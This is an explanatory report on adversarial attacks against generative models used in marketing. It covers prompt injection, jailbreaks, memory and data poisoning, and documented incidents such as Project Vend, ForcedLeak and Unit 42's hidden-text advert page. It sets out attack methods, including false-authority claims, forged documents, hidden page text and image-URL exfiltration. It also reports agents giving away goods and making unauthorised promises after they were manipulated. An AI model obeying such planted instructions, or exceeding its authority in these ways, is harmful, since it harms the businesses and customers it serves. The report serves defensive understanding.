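# Adversarial attacks on generative models used in marketing: methods, testing before release, and results in production

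## Generative models in marketing and who can attack them

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other media from patterns it learned in training. Companies use these models in marketing to answer customers, write and check adverts, make pictures, and recommend or buy products. People outside the company can often supply part of the models' input. An adversarial attack is an input or training example designed to make a model behave in a way its operator (the company running the product) or its user does not want. Robustness is how well a model or product behaves as intended when someone attacks it.

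Before release, companies usually measure robustness by the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker achieves their goal. This rate can understate the danger because real attackers revise their methods, while a test may use fixed ones. It can also overstate the danger if the test gives attackers opportunities that few people have in practice. The rate therefore means little without a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and which inputs they can write.

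### Where marketing uses these models

The most familiar deployment is the customer chatbot, which answers questions about products, deliveries and returns. Anyone who can open the shop's website can type into it. Marketing teams use copy and image generators to produce material such as forty versions of a product description or a banner for a sale. Strangers seldom type into these tools, but a supplier's product data or customer reviews may still reach them as source material. In automated advert review, a platform that sells advertising space uses a model to check each submitted advert against its rules, so everything the model examines comes from someone who wants it approved.

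Some companies also use agents, which are models that take actions through tools, such as browsing, sending email or buying. In marketing, an agent might open a customer's record to settle a complaint, or move money between campaigns in an advertising account. The harm a successful attack can do depends on the agent's tools. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that in the worst case an attacker could do anything that direct access to those tools would allow.

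Shopping assistants work for the buyer, and they have spread fast. Meta launched its agent Muse in September 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, Muse reads its user's email, fills in forms, negotiates and pays by card. It keeps working after the user closes the app and remembers preferences between sessions. A separate system called Sentinel allows low-risk tasks and asks before anything consequential. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half. Meta hopes to earn money from transaction fees as well as subscriptions, according to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*, so it has its own financial interest in how much people buy through Muse.

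OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, also browse, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended access from its $100 plan to subscribers paying $20 a month and brought the agents to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). As a result, models will be the first to read a growing share of sellers' product pages, and they may be able to make purchases.

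### What a shop's chatbot reads

Suppose a shopper on an outdoor retailer's website asks whether a pair of boots will survive a wet weekend. The model receives far more than that sentence. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, describes a production prompt as an assembly of parts. For the boots, the shop's software might put together the following:

- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation, which cover tone, forbidden topics and the returns policy
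- descriptions of the tools the model may call, such as a stock check or an order search
- the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies
- the shopper's new question
- pages brought in by retrieval, which means fetching documents or web pages and adding them to the text the model reads: here the manufacturer's description, a care guide, perhaps a magazine's boot test
- customer reviews of the boots
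- tool results, such as the stock level and the shopper's past orders, with any delivery notes the shopper once wrote
- in products that have a memory, facts stored from earlier conversations

The shop controls the first two items. The shopper wrote part of the conversation, the manufacturer and a magazine wrote the pages, and anyone with an account may have written the reviews. The software then converts all of this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them to the model as one sequence.

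### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Web developers face a similar problem called SQL injection. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL, and a poorly written website may build a command by pasting in the name a visitor typed. If that text contains the right punctuation, the database treats the name as finished and runs the rest as a new command, which might delete every customer record. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately, so the database never interprets the name as a command.

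Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and stored values differently. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token from all the tokens so far. As David C puts it, there is no "data" or "instruction" inside the model for a defence to keep apart. In 2022 the programmer Simon Willison hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models, with one slot for the instruction and another for the material. Willison (2022), *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, records that an OpenAI model already accepted the two separately and still obeyed commands placed in the material. By April 2023 he had concluded that such an equivalent was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current models.

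Developers label the parts of the text with special markers that show where the system prompt ends and which words came from the user or a tool. They also train the model to use tool output as information without following instructions in it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activity reflects these labels. The researchers trained simple classifiers on that activity, using identical passages under each label so that the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. They then gave a short conversation about gardening to gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open-weight model. The classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's words.

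The way a passage sounded therefore affected the model more than its label did, and a second experiment points to style as a cause. The researchers forged passages of reasoning that argued for a forbidden request, and the forgeries worked in 61% of attempts. When another model reworded them, keeping the argument but removing the target model's habits of phrasing, the success rate fell to 10%. A model could similarly give a product review the shopper's authority if the review sounds like a shopper's request. Most planted commands still fail against a well-trained model. In the same study, plain injections against a web-reading agent succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one. Ye and colleagues argue that such resistance comes largely from familiarity with known attacks, which would leave models exposed to new ones.

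*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of such attacks is impossible, however much training is used, in models that represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space with no enforced separation. The theorem does not limit how rare a developer can make successful attacks, and it does not cover designs that enforce a separation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists possible designs that would enforce one, including blocks of text that can never act as commands and outside programs that decide which content may authorise an action. The survey describes today's labels and warnings as useful, but not as a hard boundary.

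Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt an agent's work even when the agent follows no outside instruction, for example by ending up in the values it passes to a tool. If a listing contains a false price, a shopping agent can copy that price into its comparison and pick the wrong kettle while following only its user's instructions.

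### How the attacks got their names

According to Rijo, the company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI in May 2022 and called it command injection. That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that a line inside a text for translation could override the instruction to translate it. Willison named it "prompt injection" a day later, on 12 September. Within the week, Twitter users had hijacked an early target, a recruitment startup's marketing bot that replied to posts about remote work. Willison soon followed with a post titled *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022).

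In these cases the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker could instead place instructions on a web page, in an email or inside an image and wait for someone else's model to read them. Text invisible to human visitors affected the Bing chatbot in Microsoft's browser when it read the page. They foresaw uses including undisclosed advertisements and hiding chosen sources, both of which would interest a marketer.

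In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an official taxonomy that sorts attacks on generative models by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker controls. Other sources still use terms loosely, especially "injection" and "jailbreaking", which Willison (2024) objects to treating as synonyms. He says injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters in the model itself (definition reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*).

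### The main types of attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. For example, a user might get a brand's public slogan generator to write racist slogans by presenting the request as dialogue for a play.

Direct prompt injection is text that a user types to override the operator's instructions. A shopper might tell a furniture shop's chatbot that a manager has lifted the limit on discount codes. The model's developer has no rule against discounts, so the shopper is trying to override only the shop's instructions.

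In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a model later reads for someone else. For example, a seller might hide an instruction in a kettle's description for any shopping assistant to rank that kettle first. The shopper who asked the assistant for a comparison never sees the instruction.

Memory poisoning plants a false fact or instruction in an assistant's stored memory so that it affects later conversations. A web page about running shoes might get an assistant to record that its user prefers a certain brand, and this false preference would then influence recommendations months later. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that an injection could persist if the assistant copied it into memory.

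Data poisoning adds chosen examples to training data to make the trained model misbehave. A competitor might seed public forums with posts that tie a rival's name to product recalls, hoping that a developer will use them to train a model that writes advertising copy. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy domains on such a list and replace their content. Deleting poisoned examples from a dataset doesn't fix a model already trained on them, whereas false documents in a chatbot's retrieval library stop affecting its answers once someone deletes them.

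### Who attacks, and what they can write

| Attacker | What they can write | What they want | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Chat messages, order notes, reviews | A refund, discount or promise the shop does not offer | The shop |
| Prankster | Chat messages, public replies to a brand's account | An embarrassing answer to share | The brand |
| Competitor | Web pages, comparison articles, reviews, large volumes of chat | Recommendations moved away from a rival; the rival's system prompt; higher running costs for the rival | The rival, and shoppers who get worse advice |
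| Seller | Listings, product images, adverts | A higher ranking, or approval for an advert that breaks the rules | Shoppers, honest sellers, the marketplace |
| Fraudster | Emails, fake shops, web forms, adverts | Payments, passwords, customer records | The assistant's user, or the shop's customers |
| Supplier of a model or dataset | Training examples, or the model itself | Hidden behaviour that a chosen word or phrase sets off | The operator and everyone who uses the product |

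The entry on running costs refers to "denial of wallet", the term used in the UK government's guidance *AI Insights* for an attack that makes a model process so much text that the service becomes too expensive to run. Even an honest supplier may pass on a dataset that somebody else has poisoned.

NIST's taxonomy lists four capabilities behind these entries. The customer and the prankster have query access, meaning they can send the model messages. Sellers and fraudsters rely mostly on resource control, the ability to alter pages or documents that the model will read. The other two capabilities are control of the training data and control of the model itself. Suppliers mainly hold these, although anyone who publishes on the open web controls a small share of the training data. A shop that tests only what customers type into its chatbot has not tested for attacks that use the other three capabilities.

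### Access to weights and access to outputs

Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. In what security researchers call the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. The attacker can then calculate which change of wording pushes the model towards a chosen answer, and can run any number of trials on a private computer with no operator watching. They can also retrain a copy until it stops refusing requests.

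In the black-box setting, the attacker has access only to the model's outputs, and so sends a message, reads the reply and tries again. Each attempt passes through the operator's systems, so the operator can log it, cap the number of tries or close the account. Attackers often have more access than this but less than full access. Some services return the probability of each word along with the text, which gives the attacker more detailed feedback, and an attacker may know the system prompt without knowing the weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a few fixed questions extracted more than 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. *AI Insights* therefore advises against defences that depend on secrecy.

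Most attackers of a shop's chatbot have only black-box access, but attacks developed on a model with public weights sometimes transfer to closed models. A competitor can therefore develop an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one. A seller who plants text in a kettle listing can also test it by asking the marketplace's assistant for a kettle, as any shopper would.

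## Attacks typed into a company's chatbot

A customer or prankster can attack a company's chatbot by typing into it. Some of these attacks are jailbreaks, but most are direct prompt injections. An injection breaks only the company's own rules, so the request itself may be harmless. For example, a user might ask a restaurant's chatbot to write Python code, which would be fine for a general assistant but is not something the restaurant wants to pay for.

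### How a message displaces the shop's instructions

Suppose the outdoor retailer's system prompt tells its chatbot to discuss only the shop's products and to offer no discounts. A successful attack leaves those sentences in place but reduces their effect on the answer:

1. The shopper sends a request along with a reason why the usual rules do not apply to it.
2. The shop's software adds this message to the rest of the prompt.
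3. The system prompt makes a refusal more likely, while the shopper's reason makes a helpful answer more likely. Developers also train these models to be helpful, which favours the shopper.
4. If the reply grants part of the request, it becomes part of the conversation. The model now reads a text in which the chatbot has already made one exception, and a second exception fits that text better than the first did.
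5. If the chatbot has tools, the software may act on the reply, for instance by creating a discount code.

Four results matter most to a brand. The chatbot may swear at a customer or disparage the company, and the customer can publish a screenshot. It may quote a price or make a promise that nobody at the company approved. It may do unrelated work, such as programming, at the company's expense. Or it may disclose its system prompt, which can contain unannounced offers and the conditions for granting refunds, and helps an attacker decide what to try next. *AI Insights* describes most vendors' products as quite resilient to such leaks, but the extraction research cited by Vassilev and colleagues is less encouraging.

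### Families of technique

In a role-play attack, the attacker asks the model to play a character who would break the rules. For example, the attacker may tell the model that it is a different assistant with different duties. *AI Insights* lists this among the first things attackers try.

Gradual escalation spreads the request over many turns. An attacker might start by asking how the returns policy works, then discuss an imaginary exception, and finally ask for a real one. Each message is only slightly different from one the model has already answered, so a filter that checks messages one at a time may find nothing wrong.

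In a false-authority attack, a user can claim to be the shop's manager or a regulator. The model cannot see who is typing, so unless other software verifies the claim, it can judge the claim only by how plausible it sounds.

Encoding disguises the request in a cipher, an unusual alphabet or a rarely used language. A capable model can often decode it, but a guardrail (a separate filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs) may look only for forbidden words in plain English.

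Repeated sampling means sending the same message many times, which takes no skill. It can work because chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so a message that is refused nine times may be answered on the tenth. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, and an operator can limit their number. But a prankster needs only one success to screenshot, so a success rate per attempt means little without the number of attempts the product allows.

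Attackers combine these techniques, and some use programs to search for wording that beats a published defence.

### The Chevrolet dealer and DPD

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was browsing the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, when he noticed that its chat window ran on ChatGPT. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), White asked it for a Python script and got one. The screenshots spread, and other people tried the chatbot to see what else it would do. One of them, Chris Bakke, instructed it to agree with whatever the customer said, then got it to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for a dollar. The chatbot replied that the offer was legally binding. The Decoder reported that others obtained cheap offers by posing as the dealership's manager.

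The dealer did not honour the sale, so it suffered little beyond some embarrassment and the loss of its chatbot, which the vendor, Fullpath, switched off on that site. Several hundred other dealers used Fullpath's chatbots. About a day after the first reports, The Autopian tried some and found that they refused anything unrelated to cars. Restricting topics stops free programming help, but it cannot by itself stop a false price, because the price of a Tahoe is on topic. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes failed attempts to repeat the trick. Either Fullpath had fixed that too, or the trick had never been reliable.

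The viral screenshots showed only successful attacks. Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, told Business Insider that people had kept trying for hours, that far more attempts failed than succeeded, and that the chatbot never disclosed confidential dealership data. Horwitz had a commercial reason to say so, but Business Insider read some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused. Nobody has published a count of the attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated.

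A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel firm DPD, had trouble getting past its chatbot to a human. He asked it to swear, recommend better delivery firms and exaggerate its hatred of DPD. The chatbot called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world" and criticised the company in a haiku. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that one post about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours. The incident brought DPD bad publicity but no reported financial loss.

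DPD said the AI part of its chat had worked for years until an error followed a system update the day before. The company disabled that part and began updating it. Beauchamp needed very little technique and mostly just asked. If DPD's explanation is right, the update removed whatever had prevented the answers he got, and any tests of the earlier version no longer applied. *AI Insights* similarly warns that tests and guardrails rarely transfer fully from one model version to another.

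### The shop run by Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a longer record of customers trying to influence a model. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with staff over Slack. Its system prompt included an instruction to make a profit.

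Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that staff immediately tried to make Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, misbehave. Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it handed out numerous discount codes and gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when almost every customer was staff, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, most steeply on metal cubes that Claudius bought and then priced below cost.

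Claude's training against jailbreaks evidently did not stop it from giving in to haggling. Anthropic suspected that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. A developer can train a model to refuse bomb recipes everywhere, but a blanket refusal doesn't suit discounts, because shops do give them and whether one makes sense depends on the business.

For the second phase, Anthropic moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It let Claudius see what each item had cost, told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting, and gave it a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. It added no new defences against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December account of this phase, reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after Cash arrived. Cash was only partly responsible, since it approved lenient treatment of customers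 about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled and store credits doubled while discounts fell. Staff had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so part of the improvement may reflect fewer attacks.

Anthropic then opened Claudius to new attackers in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal in November 2025. Joanna Stern, who hosted the trial for the newspaper, wrote that the older version kept strictly to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could message it. Its resistance weakened once nearly 70 journalists joined. The reporter Katherine Long spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all that was meant to last a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and all prices dropped to zero. Claudius also approved the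 purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

After a week the operators brought in the version with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash, which rejected price cuts for a while. Long then presented a forged company document and forged board minutes, according to which the board had suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed these on to Cash, which eventually accepted them, and everything was free again. Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had no independent record of who sat on the board, was a poor check on it.

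Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the growing number of messages had made it harder for the model to keep track of its goals. They also said the model had fewer guardrails than the ones Claude's ordinary users get. The journalists had three weeks, free goods to win and permission to try, a combination few shop customers have. Their success is therefore better evidence of how such a shop can fail than of how often one would.

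### The instruction hierarchy

Developers try to prevent these failures by training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The developer's own rules rank first, followed by the operator's system prompt, the user's messages, and finally tool results and retrieved pages. Developers train the model on conversations in which these sources conflict, and reward answers that follow the higher-ranked one. They also include harmless requests, such as a shopper asking for a reply in Spanish, so that the model does not refuse requests just because the system prompt doesn't mention them.

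In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) modelled their experiments on chatbots they had found on real websites, and injected requests for unauthorised tasks such as programming. These requests succeeded in 0–25% of cases when the software correctly labelled who wrote each piece of text, and in 25–100% when it did not, as with plugins that let a visitor forge the conversation history. A strictly worded system prompt could effectively block these requests, but gave only limited protection when the attacker tried to make the chatbot call a tool with values the attacker chose.

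Even so, the ranking is a tendency, and no separate permission check enforces it. Training makes the model more likely to obey the operator, but how much more likely depends on the wording, the length of the conversation and how closely the case resembles the training examples. The model must also identify whose text it is reading, and Ye and colleagues found that the text's style affected this more than the labels did.

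In many attacks, the user's request also doesn't appear to conflict with the operator's instructions, so the hierarchy has nothing to resolve. Claudius was told to make a profit, and the person who talked it into buying a PlayStation for "marketing purposes" presented the purchase as a way to do that. A model that always ranks the operator above the user could still give a discount to a shopper who falsely says that the manager has approved it.

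### Incidents in 2026

In February 2026 the owner of a small British business wrote on Reddit that a customer had talked its chatbot into an 80% discount. The owner said the chatbot had answered questions outside business hours for over six months without trouble. Hinojosa recounts in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the customer spent an hour moving the conversation from arithmetic to percentages off an imaginary order, and the chatbot then offered a discount that began at 25%. The customer received a code, which the shop's system rejected, then paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and wrote the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The story is anonymous and one-sided, but if it is accurate, the checkout prevented the loss because the chatbot could not create a valid discount code.

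In March, people discovered that the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering chatbot would write code, which had also been the Chevrolet dealer's first problem. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that the developer Maksim Soltan worked out how the chat window communicated with the model behind it. Rob Dezendorf then connected that model to a programming tool, so users no longer needed Chipotle's website. Chipotle soon blocked this access. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) says the company had risked spending significant sums on tokens, but a law professor told Gizmodo that the activity had not meaningfully affected its costs. Neither gives a figure. According to CX Foundation, Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, was still answering off-topic requests that month.

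A chatbot that could change account details did much more damage. Attackers asked Meta's AI support assistant to link a new email address to somebody else's Instagram account. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the attackers used it to reset the password. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June that instructions for the attack were circulating on Telegram. Meta later told the Maine attorney general that the campaign had compromised up to 20,225 accounts. The Decoder reported that it lasted nearly seven weeks. According to SecurityWeek, the cosmetics retailer Sephora's account was reportedly among those compromised, so an attack on one company's chatbot can harm another company's brand. Meta disabled the assistant, cancelled the reset links and made affected users choose new passwords.

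In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argued that Meta could not block this whole class of tactics, and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for account recovery. GovTech's *How many Instagram accounts were hacked using an AI support bot?* quotes Meta's narrower explanation that a bug in separate code kept the system from properly checking that the email address matched the account. If so, the attackers hardly needed to deceive the model, since ordinary software should have rejected the address whatever the chatbot wrote. Both explanations support using an identity check that no message to the chatbot can alter. Krebs on Security reports that, according to the hackers, the method failed on accounts with a second login step.

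The security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire found similar gaps in customer-service chatbots and earned over $50,000 in a few weekends from bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws. Heaton (2026) describes one of his methods in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* The method used a common chatbot option, emailing the customer a transcript of the chat. De Ceukelaire forged a sender's address so that the chatbot treated him as a genuine customer, then typed an instruction that made it send what was in effect a phishing email to someone else from the company's own support address.

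### Whether a company must keep its chatbot's promises

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise involved an error, not an attack. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied in time, but did not get the reduced fare.

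In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of it was accurate and another was not.

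The decision carries limited weight. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal mailing list, Hedley (2024) called the decision low-level and rather superficially analysed. Air Canada did not supply the contract terms it relied on or any information about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot may not have used a generative model.

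Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that the airline owed a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it had been careless, Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and doing so caused a loss. A user who extracts a promise by manipulation might establish the first three. The claim would probably fail on reasonable reliance, because someone who has just told a chatbot to agree with everything knows that its agreement is not the dealer's decision.

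In *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?*, Helms, Krieser and Wolf (2024) see almost no chance that a court would enforce the Tahoe sale. They compare absurd offers by chatbots to *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a 1999 American case in which a man claimed a Harrier jet because of a joke in a television advert, and lost. They are less sure about a chatbot that a company presents as a way to make contracts, because a malfunction might not release the company from the contract unless the customer could reasonably have noticed it.

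Hinojosa would hold companies to more of their chatbots' promises. The argument relies on apparent authority, the doctrine that a business is bound by someone it has led customers to believe can act for it. The business chooses and controls the chatbot, and customers cannot tell which of its promises anyone authorised. This reasoning is persuasive when the customer is honest, but much less so when the customer has manipulated the chatbot. Hinojosa accepts that the British customer's own conduct made that case easier to resolve.

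Ordinary bargaining falls somewhere in between. In 2026, a Toronto BMW dealership's chatbot, Quinn, offered a customer $27,162.79 for his car after confusing his loan balance with the car's value. He asked for $28,000, and Quinn replied that this sounded reasonable, according to The Autopian. The dealership withdrew the offer, then reinstated the original figure after the broadcaster CBC got in touch, reportedly at an extra cost of about $7,000 (Canadian Auto Dealer, *It's okay to stub your toe*, 2026). No court ruled on the dispute. Customers may push for a better price in good faith, so a judge would probably ask whether the price was believable and whether the customer had lied to get it. A 25% discount would be more likely to be upheld than an 80% one.

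Manipulating a chatbot can also harm someone who took no part in it. With a method like De Ceukelaire's, an attacker might send another customer a false refund offer from the company's own address. The tribunal's reasoning fits that customer far better than it fits the attacker, because the customer would have done nothing to make relying on the offer unreasonable. The customer would still have to prove that the company had been careless.

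## Instructions hidden in reviews, listings, forms and adverts

Indirect prompt injections can enter marketing systems through reviews, product listings, web forms and adverts. The planted text can redirect a purchase, get a scam advert approved or expose customer records.

### From a planted review to a changed order

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, built StakeBench, a set of attacks on shopping agents. One group of these attacks changes where a parcel goes:

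1. The attacker posts a review on a product page. It resembles a notice about a delivery problem and gives a different address for orders.
2. Later, a shopper asks an agent to buy the product with the account's saved address and card.
3. The agent searches the shop and opens the product page. Its software adds the page's text, including the review, to the prompt that already contains the shopper's request.
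4. If the model treats the notice as genuine, the agent enters the attacker's address at the checkout.
5. The agent pays and reports that the order is complete.

The attacker uses the review form as any customer would, and the agent uses the ordinary checkout, so the attack doesn't require breaking into the shop's systems. A shopper who has delegated the purchase may not notice the wrong address until the parcel fails to arrive.

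A reviewer controls only the words of the review, so the planted text has to pass for an ordinary comment. A website owner can also hide text from human visitors, because people see the page as the browser displays it, while many agents read the text in its code. White letters on a white background, for example, are invisible to a person but reach the model like any other text. An agent that works from screenshots avoids this trick, but according to Rijo, the security team at the browser company Brave showed that instructions in a screenshot could reach an agent that never processed the page's code.

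### The lethal trifecta

Some agents can do far more damage than others after reading the same planted text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

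Ordinary images and links can carry data to an attacker. To display an image, a browser sends a request to the image's web address, and whoever runs the server there can read the whole request. If an agent puts a customer's email in the address of an image on the attacker's server, the attacker receives the email when the image loads. A link works similarly when the user clicks it. Rijo describes an earlier case, EchoLeak, in which a single crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the victim clicking anything.

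Suppose a hotel chain runs an agent that searches social media for the chain's name, looks up the bookings of guests who complain, and posts replies. Anyone can write a post that mentions the hotel, so the agent reads untrusted content. It also has access to private bookings and could disclose them in its public replies. An attacker could post a complaint containing a fake note from the hotel's support team that tells the agent to quote another guest's booking in its answer. If the agent complied, the attacker could read the booking in the reply.

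The chain cannot keep strangers' posts away from this agent, because the agent is meant to read them. It could remove the agent's access to bookings and have it invite guests to contact the hotel privately. Alternatively, an employee could approve each reply before it goes out. That stops data from leaking through public replies, but the screen that shows the draft must not load images from outside addresses, or data could leave before the employee approves the reply.

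Willison considers the agent's ability to send data out generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove. He distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% or even 99% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. His rule concerns data theft, however, and even without access to bookings, the hotel's agent could still follow a planted instruction to insult a guest in public and embarrass the hotel.

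### ForcedLeak: a sales form that exposed customer records

In July 2025 the security company Noma discovered a flaw, which it called ForcedLeak, that let a stranger use a marketing form to extract data through Salesforce's Agentforce platform. Companies use Agentforce to run AI agents that work with the customer records they keep in Salesforce. Another Salesforce feature, Web-to-Lead, lets marketing teams put a form on a website or a trade-show stand. Each completed form becomes the record of a potential customer, known as a lead.

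*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a security forum repost of Noma's own disclosure. Noma looked for a form field with room for several instructions and used the description field, which accepted 42,000 characters, while the name, company and email fields accepted 40 to 80. Noma filled it with what looked like a customer's questions. One asked for the email addresses of other leads, and the next asked for an image whose web address would include the answer.

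The text then stayed in the database until an employee gave Agentforce a routine task, such as checking the new lead and answering its questions. Agentforce looked up the email addresses and added the image to its reply. The request for that image carried the addresses to Noma's server. Willison called the flaw a classic example of the trifecta. The customer database held the private data, the form supplied the untrusted content, and the image request sent the data out.

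Salesforce already guarded against this by letting its pages load images only from domains on an approved list. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5, which gave Noma a destination that Salesforce's software still allowed.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. The score reflects potential rather than actual damage. Noma's disclosure describes a demonstration on a system Noma had set up and reports no theft by real attackers.

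Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on 28 July. Salesforce introduced the fix on 8 September, according to Martin (2025) in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, and Noma published the flaw on 25 September. Salesforce also regained control of the expired domain. As the security firm PromptArmor explains, Salesforce's software now replaces any web address that is not on a trusted list with a placeholder before displaying an agent's answer. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* shows the same protection on by default in another of its agent products.

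This fix works even if Agentforce doesn't recognise the attack and follows the planted text, because ordinary software removes the image's address after the model writes it. But the planted text still reaches the model, which may follow it in some other way. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* describe a separate precaution from August 2025, which required agents to get a person's confirmation before actions such as cancelling an order, resetting a password or changing a customer's contact details. Confirmation for those actions would not have stopped ForcedLeak, which needed only a database search and an image.

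CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reported a second attack through lead forms in April. The firm Capsule Security had used a public lead form to make Agentforce email lead records to an outsider. Removing web addresses from displayed answers does not block this attack, because the data leaves by email. Salesforce called the email route "configuration-specific", meaning that it depended on how a customer had set up the agent. Capsule also found a similar weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

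The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classed Capsule's findings as harm that had already occurred, while CSO Online presented them as security research. The products did release data, but researchers extracted it to prove a flaw, which is weaker evidence of harm than criminals robbing a company's customers.

### The scam page written for an AI advert checker

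An attacker can also profit from planted text without stealing data. When a model decides which adverts reach the public, text planted in a scam advert could get the scam approved, even if the model has no access to private records and no way to contact outsiders.

In December 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page designed to influence an AI reviewer's verdict on an advert. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes how the page advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented reader comments. Hidden text claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advert and directed any AI reviewer to approve it.

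Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts in the page's code. The attackers had even labelled some of them by method. Their methods fell into several groups:

- They made text invisible to people by setting its size to zero, matching it to the background or placing it far off the screen.
- They put text in parts of the code that a browser does not display, such as the attributes of page elements.
- They used scripts to add text after the page had loaded, sometimes with a delay, so that a scanner that checked the page only once would miss it.
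- They disguised suspicious words from keyword filters with lookalike letters, invisible characters, encodings and translations.

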